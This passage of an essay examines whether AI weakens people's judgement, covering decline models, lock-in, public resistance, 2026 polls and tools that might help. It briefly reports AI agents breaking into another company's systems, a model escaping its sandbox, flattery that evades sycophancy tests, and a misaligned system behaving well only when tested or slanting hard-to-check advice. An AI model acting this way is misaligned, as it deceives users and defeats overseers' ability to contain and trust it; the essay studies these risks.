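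The model also leaves out older people. Robbins objected in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that its generations do not overlap and each consists of identical people, and argued that including older people who pass on what they know would change the results about stability. Acemoglu and colleagues did consider AI that makes its own discoveries, as it has in games and mathematics. In that case, knowledge never falls to zero, but it can still get stuck at a low level.

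The paper's remedy shows how recovery could fail. The MIT Stone Center, which issued the paper, summarised the remedy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to get public knowledge back above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. The moratorium works only if society still has enough knowledge to recover without AI, the regulator understands the problem, and people obey the regulator. In the model, society's decline does not affect the regulator, but real regulators learn from the same doctors, newspapers and AI systems as everyone else.

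### Lock-in on purpose

None of these models includes anyone who wants the decline to last. The philosopher William MacAskill considers what could happen if someone did in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He starts from the objection that history has always been in flux, so nothing people do now is likely to matter in the distant future. He replies that AI could remove the causes of that flux. In the past, rulers died, they could not fully control what the next generation believed, and inventions or foreign rivals disrupted their plans.

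MacAskill describes how a dominant government could replace its mortal officials with an AI that enforces a constitution. The government would keep copies of the original AI in several places. As the AI's successors learned and changed, the government could load the original to check that they still had the same goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle what the American constitution means.

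MacAskill also expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator would not need to spy on subjects designed to approve of him. Even without a dictator, MacAskill worries about people choosing their successors' preferences, because moral progress may depend on young people who have not absorbed all their elders' views. If each generation could design the next, it might pass on its moral mistakes without any ill intent.

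The rulers would not need any of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for ten years and uses that time to make another 20 years likely, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and concludes that the point of no return could come well before the means of permanent control exist. After ten such stages the government would have lasted 10,230 years. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it would have a 35% chance of lasting that long (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 50% per stage, the chance would be about one in a thousand. So its chance of lasting depends heavily on whether power gets easier to keep over time, and no government has yet shown that it does.

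MacAskill assumes that AI with general human-level abilities will probably arrive this century and lead to an explosion of new technology. He writes more about power and values than about people's ability to notice mistakes, but his argument means that a loss of judgement would not have to last for ever by itself, only until a person or an AI system had secured the next stage.

### What could block recovery

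People who suspect that an AI system is misleading them need something to check its claims against. Lost skills can come back if the records survive. For about 1,400 years nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, until Jean-François Champollion deciphered them in 1822 with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which has the same decree in hieroglyphs and Greek. Measurements that nobody made are harder to replace. The ministry that cancelled its rent survey could train new statisticians, but it couldn't go back and survey tenants during the missing years.

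Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are more pessimistic about skills. In their model, people learn faster when they already have some skill, so those who have lost nearly all of it recover extremely slowly even if the AI disappears. They put the timescale at 100/α, where α is the rate of learning. But their equation implies that people who stopped using AI altogether would regain half their full skill after about 4.6/α, even if they started from nothing. They fitted the model to a single measurement of decline in each of four fields, including aviation and medicine, and to countries' school test scores. None of these data come from people relearning a skill, so they can't show whether the loss is close to irreversible.

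Recovery would also be harder if there were no other societies to point out the mistake, or if whoever controlled the main AI systems withheld evidence of failures from the people who might act on it. In the invented model, either change would keep erosion high after people's capacity fell below 0.5.

Children who grow up with AI would have no memory of doing without it, but it will take decades for them to replace the workers who remember. Someone who was 22 when ChatGPT came out in 2022 will be 67 in 2067, so until the 2060s most workplaces could still include people who learned their trade before chatbots. Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves out these older people, who can help only if they keep practising and somebody asks them.

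### What could restore judgement

Rival AI systems could take over part of the outsider's role. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) describes simulations in which 60 people judge whether a claim is true, each combining their own evidence with an AI's prediction. When they all used the same AI, which was right 85% of the time, the crowd was also right 85% of the time. When each person had a separate AI that was equally accurate but made its own mistakes, the crowd was right 99% of the time. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

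In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that retrains on beliefs it has already influenced. When it retrained too quickly, they found no way of weighting people's views that reliably improved what society learned across different social networks. Several local systems, each trained on the views of people who knew its subject, did reliably help, and replacing them with one global system made people worse informed about at least one subject. This result is also purely theoretical, but it suggests that a country with separate medical, legal and local news systems would find its mistakes more easily than one that put every question to the same assistant.

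Young people could also react against AI, as young people before them have reacted against their parents' religion or politics. Companies may find it hard to keep teenagers loyal to what their parents use, even if the same systems teach both generations.

An undeniable failure might reverse the loss faster. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants were shown the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they weren't shown it, they went along with the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the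 unreliable one 48% of the time.

People can lose trust in a bad adviser after only a few mistakes, provided that someone shows them the mistakes. The researchers in the experiment could do this because they knew the answers, but in ordinary life people have to learn of the mistakes some other way, such as from a measurement, a rival or a disaster.

Even a disaster may go unacknowledged until an outsider detects it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive particles on their shoes, Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet television announced the accident that evening. The Swedes could detect the radiation without relying on Soviet instruments. An AI system that shut down a power grid would be about as hard to hide. If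 an AI system gave ministers slightly slanted advice for ten years, nothing would alert people to the failure, and they could recognise it only if somebody had kept an independent record of what the advice should have been.

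## Are people still able to notice the problem and object?

Each step the argument describes would be easier to stop if people saw it coming and resisted. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they probably would. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he criticised scenarios in which AI gradually weakens society while the public passively watches.

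### The missing opposition

Jedlička concentrates on two scenarios. The first is gradual disempowerment, as described by Kulveit and colleagues. The second comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption could pile up until society collapses. She compares this to the fable of the frog that stays in the pot because the water heats slowly.

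Jedlička accepts that both scenarios connect changes in the economy, politics and culture, but objects that they count only the feedback that makes things worse. Suppose a company replaces some of its staff with AI and spends the savings on lobbying, which lets it replace more. The remaining staff might also go on strike and win a contract that limits the company's use of AI. He thinks leaving out such responses makes people look much more passive than they have been in the past.

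People act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers may turn against AI because they blame it for layoffs that bad management caused.

People may also organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in recent hunger strikes, attempts to spoil AI's training data and American screenwriters' 2023 campaign for limits on AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to form a bloc to defend it.

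Kulveit and colleagues write that disempowerment could be global and permanent. Jedlička replies that countries are unlikely to follow the same path. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. A single decision can also redirect a technology for generations, as when Britain's Parliament settled a dispute over railway gauges in 1846.

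Close contact with AI could make people more or less likely to object to it. Some will grow attached to it and defend it. Others may feel what psychologists call reactance, the urge to win back a freedom they feel they are losing. A teenager whose AI tutor always tells her what to do might rebel against it, as she might against a parent.

Jedlička combines these ideas in the term "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development, after which AI would transform the world. A social singularity would be an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold, and it could happen before the threshold is reached. It would have to be strong enough to change how companies build AI or how governments control it, so ordinary protests would not count. A prediction that AI will take over could prevent the takeover by frightening people into action.

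He does not claim that this will happen. People may ignore warnings, and a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also warns against survivorship bias, which means judging a risk only by those who survived it. Societies that have corrected themselves so far might fail to do so against something cleverer than they are. Some dangers have become clear only after people came to depend on their source, as with fossil fuels.

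### What resistance needs

Most of Jedlička's historical examples involve people who could see what was hurting them, such as weavers who knew that machines had taken their work. His critique is therefore stronger against scenarios of mass unemployment than against a loss of judgement that happens before any material harm.

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument also reply, with good reason, that people need leverage to resist and that AI would take it away. The screenwriters could stop production for nearly five months because studios had nobody else to write their scripts. The Luddites had less leverage. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. On Kulveit's account, governments too could eventually ignore a strike without serious consequences.

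Resistance also requires shared understanding, just as a bank run happens only if many customers reach the same conclusion at about the same time. If a thousand people who had lost their jobs each asked an AI assistant why, and were told it was because of interest rates or their own outdated skills, they might never discover that they had a common complaint.

People would lose their leverage gradually, and they could object while they still had some. Most people in democracies still do work that employers need and have votes that politicians want, so events in 2026 are a reasonable test of whether they notice the problem in time.

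### What Americans told pollsters

American opinion polls show little sign that people have stopped noticing the problem. The table uses questions that pollsters have asked more than once, taken from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

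| Pollster and date of results | What people answered | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | The increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | 52% | 37% in 2021 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 53% | Little different in March 2026 |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | They want more regulation of AI | 66% | 60% in December 2025 |

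In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and more reports of AI agents misbehaving followed. Quinnipiac's polls found almost the same level of worry in March, before these incidents, as in September, after them. Two other surveys suggest the same. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In late September, 64% thought it was developing too quickly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). This comparison is rough because the pollsters and the wording differed.

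Most of the worry therefore came before the incidents. Among people aged 30 and over, it rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Among those under 30, it kept climbing, from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026, according to *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (Beril, 2026). Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. This supports Jedlička, because people became more worried without a disaster to prompt them. But people watch the job market closely, and many young people were looking for work.

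Public support for pausing AI development depends on how pollsters ask the question. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed rules, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Most people want more caution, but it would be a mistake to say that half the country wants a halt.

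An October survey by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked almost directly about the loss of judgement. It found that 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This was nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of human extinction (33%), and it included majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A public that gives this answer can probably still recognise the danger.

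But people can expect others to lose their judgement without suspecting that they are losing their own. In the same survey, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 50% said it was good for them personally. In Pew's February survey, 28% of adults said chatbots made them better informed and 5% said chatbots made them less informed. About half of adults used chatbots, so these figures are roughly 57% and 10% of users. Many of those who said they were better informed may be right, but the analysts whom Anthropic's agent influenced would probably have said the same.

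People usually ask for human oversight as a safeguard. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that Americans were open to AI doing many healthcare tasks but largely wanted a person to review its work. A doctor's review would catch a wrong dose if the doctor knew the right one. Review would help less if the AI had influenced how the doctor thought about the case.

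### From worry to action

Some people did act. California and New York passed laws on advanced AI in 2025, before the summer's incidents. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the November elections, 43 cities had voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Voters also elected two architects of state AI laws to the House of Representatives, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado.

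The idea of gradual disempowerment reached a general audience too. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explained it with the story of a hammer factory whose owner has to replace his workers because a rival has already done so. In the article, Jay Chooi, who runs a company that measures what robots can do, said most people still did not realise AI could take over just by automating everything, as its makers intend. Critics were able to publish the idea and find readers, though one article can't show that the public has understood it.

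AI companies also slowed themselves down. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models again in September, and later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

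On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, and investors might have preferred it to hurry, although a reputation for caution may also be worth money. Smaller research projects continued during the delay (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*).

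### Money, refusal and habit

The political money went to both sides. Leading the Future, a funding network backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million on the elections. Public First, which Amodei and other safety advocates fund, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million by its own count. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats.

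The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost by 35% to 39%. Leading the Future's side spent about $8 million against him and the other side spent about $15 million supporting him, so it is hard to say that money decided the result. The spending may have drawn attention to AI. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

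After the primary, many OpenAI employees objected to their president's donations to Leading the Future, and he withdrew a planned $25 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. One candidate for governor of Florida accepted over $2 million of advertising from Leading the Future, then supported state regulations that its funders opposed.

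In these elections, the industry's money did not silence its critics or visibly reduce public concern, but it could still stop those critics from getting what they want. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its opponents have many chances to block it. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and voters who don't know who paid for an advertisement can't easily judge the funder's motives. Both networks get most of their money from people in technology who want AI to succeed, and voters who want to stop its development have no comparable funder.

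President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". He refuses to slow development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects AI to threaten his job, told a reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Scott distinguished this feeling of powerlessness from the belief that the powerful deserve their position.

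The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and 24% now use one every day. Six in ten read the AI summaries above their search results. Since 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, at least 12% of adults must have held that view and used chatbots (63 + 49 − 100 = 12), and the true figure is probably much higher.

People can reasonably rely on AI while worrying about it, just as people who worry about traffic still drive to work. Navigator Research found that most of AI's heaviest users also wanted more regulation, which suggests that reliance has not yet weakened their wish for rules. But the pollsters asked about rules that would barely inconvenience most people. Quinnipiac, for example, found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Pollsters would learn more about a possible loss of will by asking people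 whether they would give up their own AI assistant for six months while inspectors examined it.

### Would people react to slow erosion?

OpenAI's pauses followed specific, datable events, and people reacted to data centres they could see from the road. These reactions show that people's judgement works when there is something to see. They don't show that anyone would react if officials' questions got slightly worse each year for ten years.

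Anthropic's delay is a partial exception, since the company said no incident had caused it. But it came after a summer of incidents across the industry, and it addressed dangers that could cause sudden disaster, such as theft of the model. Amodei also wants the law to require outside audits, focused mainly on biological and cyber threats, loss of control over AI systems, and national security. An auditor could approve a model in all of these areas without checking whether its users were getting worse at thinking for themselves.

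People sometimes respond to changes too slow to notice. Nobody could feel the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rising by a fraction of a percent a year, but Charles Keeling began measuring it on a Hawaiian mountain in 1958, and his record helped persuade scientists and then governments, though serious action took decades. The following measurements would help show whether people respond to a gradual loss of judgement or only to incidents.

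| What to measure | If people react only to incidents | If they also notice slow erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI, using the same question every month | It jumps after an incident and then fades | It also rises in quiet months as people hand over more decisions |
| Responses to a study that finds lost skills but no victims | Employers and regulators wait until someone gets hurt | They change their practice because of the study |
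| What laws and audits make companies test | Hacking, weapons and loss of control | Effects on users' judgement as well |
| Experts' scores on a task without AI, and the scores they predict | Scores fall but predictions do not | Experts predict the fall |
| Errors that researchers plant in AI summaries, with the institution's consent | Staff miss more each year and carry on as before | Staff start checking more of the summaries against the originals |

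Some of this evidence already exists. Pew's figures rose for years without a major incident, which counts against the idea that people react only to incidents, though they may have been reacting to news about jobs. The Polish study, in which doctors found fewer growths without AI, would suit the second measurement, since researchers could check whether hospitals changed their training because of it. A first step, according to CBS News, is tracking how much work people hand over to AI. Researchers could then see whether worry rises with reliance on AI or only with news coverage.

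Comparing people's scores with their predictions is probably the most useful measure, because it directly tests whether they notice their own decline. Suppose a regulator's staff, working without AI, find 80% of the faults in a set of old safety reports and predict about that. Five years later they find 60% but still predict 80%. No accident has happened and nobody has complained, but the staff now find a quarter fewer faults without AI and don't know it. The test only works if someone chooses the reports and marks the answers without help from the AI that the staff normally use.

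## Can AI strengthen judgement instead?

A regulator's staff whose own skill has declined might find only 60% of the faults in a safety report by themselves but 95% with an AI system's help, so the public would be safer despite the decline. Before AI, evidence of a danger often failed to reach the people who needed it. British factory inspectors reported in 1930 that asbestos dust was scarring workers' lungs, yet builders went on sawing asbestos boards for decades. An AI assistant could have explained the inspectors' findings to any builder who asked about the dust.

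People with no technical training could likewise ask an assistant to explain the test results for a new AI model and what the company did not test. If thousands did so on the day of publication, they might notice a problem before the regulator did. The persuasion experiments give some support to this hope, because AI changed people's minds mainly by giving them a lot of facts, and it can do that with true facts.

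### Correcting false beliefs

The best-known evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something else with it. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months. By contrast, most of AI's effect on political opinions wore off within about a month.

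A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. But only 27% of those who argued with the AI in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News that the needs that drew people to the theories remained, and compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry.

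In November 2026 the same team reported experiments that removed possible causes of the effect one at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Just the Facts*).

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Usual version | 10.9 |
| AI informs people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
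| Researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 6 points. In a further experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that AI also reduced conspiracy beliefs when people thought it was human. So people seem to have responded more to the evidence than to the authority of a machine, which is encouraging for their judgement.

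There would probably be much less evidence about a new danger from AI than about an old conspiracy theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer case, conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Conversations with AI reduced belief in these theories by about 7 points compared with a control group, and by about 6 points compared with a list of known facts. Two months later, people who had discussed the Trump shooting with AI were less likely to think that the truth about another attempt on his life would stay hidden. The researchers found no such effect of the Kirk conversations on beliefs about a later attack on a church.

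Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied more on urging caution and asking questions than it did with older theories. This advice was sensible, but it could also lead people to drop a correct suspicion. The researchers had told the AI to reduce belief, whatever the evidence eventually showed. If an AI company really were hiding a fault, its assistant could allay users' suspicion with the same calm reminders that nobody had proved anything.

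### Helping people forecast and agree

AI can also help people predict events. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to answer six forecasting questions. Those with an advanced AI assistant were 24–28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People's forecasts were more accurate even when the researchers had told the advanced assistant to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen.

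*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for group decisions called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each write their opinion in private. One AI model drafts many statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows people the winning statements. They vote for one and write criticisms of it, which the system uses to revise it.

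Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though these mediators were other participants who had some training and could earn a bonus. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80% to 20% scored 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points after people used the system, but did not change when they only read each other's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population.

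If the method worked for large groups, it could save a lot of time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how Americans took 20 years to agree on new rules for allocating donated kidneys. But Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five people. The system also does not check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on a misinformed statement. It might represent some people less accurately than others, such as those who don't write in standard English. And if every council used the same mediator, any slant in its statements would affect them all, though the researchers found no sign that such a slant explained how opinions changed in their assembly.

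### Forethought's proposals

The research organisation Forethought has proposed AI tools that would help whole societies reason better. Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Some tools for collective epistemics*, argue that if people could easily see what was trustworthy, honesty might become the most rewarding policy. Their proposals include:

- notes that add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet
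- software that highlights misleading rhetoric
- records of how reliable a person's past claims have been
- tests of whether AI models are honest and unbiased
- tools that trace a claim back to its source

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument about honesty. Suppose a politician gains 10 points of support from a lie that people believe and loses 30 if they catch her. If the chance of being caught is *p*, she can expect to gain 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*, so lying gains her support on average only if *p* is below 25%. Tools that raised the chance from 10% to 40% would turn an expected gain of 6 points into an expected loss of 6. But she would lose that support only if her supporters believed the tools and cared about the lie.

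Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) also proposes tools for seeing dangers early. Anyone could use them to get forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters, or to explore the likely results of a decision. The public and officials could ask what would happen if a company released a new AI model, and compare the answer with the company's claims.

Most of these tools do not exist yet in the form Forethought describes. The closest is Community Notes on the social network X, which shows a note under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X began letting AI write some of these notes in 2025, but people still decide which ones appear. This is useful because AI can write notes quickly while people with different views check them.

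### Better answers without better judgement

People whom AI has talked out of one false belief may be no better at spotting the next. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues asked 67 people to tell real news items from fake ones over a month. AI raised their accuracy by 21% while they were using it. But when they judged new items without it in the fourth week, their accuracy was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small and compared people with their own earlier scores, so boredom may explain part of the decline.

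A larger experiment tested a chatbot designed to make people think. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. The chatbot asked some participants about the picture, the source and the evidence before giving its verdict. Others received links, a written explanation or no help.

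The chatbot slightly improved people's ability to tell true captions from false ones, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later this advantage had gone, and people who had used the chatbot had got worse relative to those with no help, most clearly in India and Singapore. People given only links lost the least. Jaidka and colleagues think people may come to trust the chatbot's verdict without learning how to reach it themselves.

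AI may still be able to teach. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports that ten days after discussing a misconception with AI, people believed it 12 points less than those who had read a textbook, although the gap was smaller after two months. But the study measured only belief in one misconception. For a society to recognise new problems, people need skill in judgement as well as the right answers.

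### Safeguards and how they could fail

Developers can instruct models to make only accurate claims. Costello and colleagues found that this greatly weakened GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories, but that the model could still mislead people with true statements. The instruction also depends on the model's ability to distinguish true claims from false ones, and a company could remove it without telling anyone.

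Developers can train a model against flattery by giving it the same question from users with opposite opinions and rewarding it for giving both the same answer. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google (2023) trained models on examples in which the user's opinion had nothing to do with whether a claim was true. The models became less likely to repeat users' opinions, including on new questions. But a model can pass tests for sycophancy and still flatter people in ways the tests don't cover, as Williams and colleagues showed. It might also learn to disagree with people who are right.

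AI systems could help people judge a question by arguing both sides of it. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had neither the story nor the debate. The models could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotes were real. Debate would help less if nobody could check the evidence or if both models left out the same fact.

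An assistant could also ask for the user's view before giving its own. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people were less likely to follow wrong AI advice if they had to decide first, ask for the advice or wait for it. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. The chatbot that Jaidka and colleagues tested also asked questions first, so this method may protect a particular decision without building a lasting skill.

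Independent evaluators could randomly give some people an assistant and others none, then compare their beliefs and their unaided judgement a year later. Hewitt and colleagues' independent comparison of six models covered only short conversations. Evaluators would learn more about judgement from a longer study, but the company might replace the model before the results came out. A misaligned system might also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

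Institutions could keep some work free of AI. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that constant use of autopilot was weakening their skills. A hospital could likewise have doctors read some scans without AI, but if AI reads scans better than its doctors, some patients would get a worse diagnosis. The hospital could avoid this by having doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's. It would still have the AI's help, and a record of how well its doctors read scans without it. This fails if doctors stop trying because they know the AI's answer is coming.

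Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if a system materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Regulators don't have to prove that a company intended the harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

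The ban is a weak protection against an early loss of judgement because it requires significant harm. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but mainly harm to people's health or finances. An assistant that made millions of people slightly less likely to question AI might damage neither. The ban also does little to address honest advice that happens to push everyone the same way, like the advice in Anthropic's trial with analysts.

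### How can people check their own adviser?

People who depend on AI for their judgement must use that same judgement to assess whether the AI is improving it, and their impressions are a poor guide. Costello and colleagues found that people considered an AI that promoted conspiracy theories about as unbiased as one that debunked them. In Anthropic's bargaining experiment, people with a weaker AI agent didn't notice they were getting worse prices. Anthropic detected the difference because it had randomly assigned the agents in two of its four markets and could compare the prices.

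There is some hope, because checking work can take much less skill than doing it. Someone who can do a few sums by hand can check a calculator that does millions. Patients who can't assess a surgeon's technique can still find out how many of his patients died. Forecasts are especially easy to check, since people eventually find out which were right.

Checks on outcomes work less well when bad advice is rare. Suppose an AI system gives slanted advice on 2% of questions, and inspectors work out the right answers to 100 questions chosen at random. They have an 87% chance of finding at least one slanted answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). If the system slants only one answer in 1,000, their chance falls to about 10%. A misaligned system might also slant its advice on questions whose answers nobody will learn for years, such as whether its successor is safe.

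A rival AI system can help with those questions, because when the two systems disagree, at least one is wrong. However, systems trained on the same material may share the same bias.

Control groups without AI come closest to answering the question directly. A government could pay a few thousand randomly chosen people to avoid AI for a year, then test whether they were better or worse than everyone else at finding errors in documents. But these people would still read newspapers and talk to friends influenced by AI, so the comparison would show the effect of a person's own AI use but could miss a change that affected the whole society. To detect that, researchers would need scores from before AI became common, or from a country that used it less. Someone would also have to establish the correct answers without AI. Both the scores and the answers will be harder to get in twenty years, so it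 makes sense to start collecting them soon.

### Who would build and use better tools?

AI companies can profit from good advice when customers find out whether it was right. An insurer that relies on bad forecasts loses money and will look for a better assistant. But people rarely learn who was right in a quarrel or an election, and Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the assistant that flattered them. The market will therefore probably improve AI's advice on engineering more than its advice on politics or on AI itself. AI companies also want a reputation for honesty, which may be why OpenAI withdrew its flattering update so quickly.

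Tools that expose dishonesty will have powerful opponents. A newspaper that scored well for reliability might display its score, but one that scored badly would accuse the scorer of bias. Governments and charities could pay for such tools, but many people would distrust a government that rated its own critics. Even neutral fact-checkers struggle to keep support. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, after years of complaints that the programme was politically biased.

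People also have to want to use the tools. Researchers paid participants to argue with an AI about their conspiracy theories, and someone who is sure of a theory has little reason to do that unpaid. Nearly half of the Beijing students who were offered free access to foreign news never used it. Companies could avoid this problem by building the tools into assistants that people already use, but they would then decide how closely the tools examined the companies' own products.
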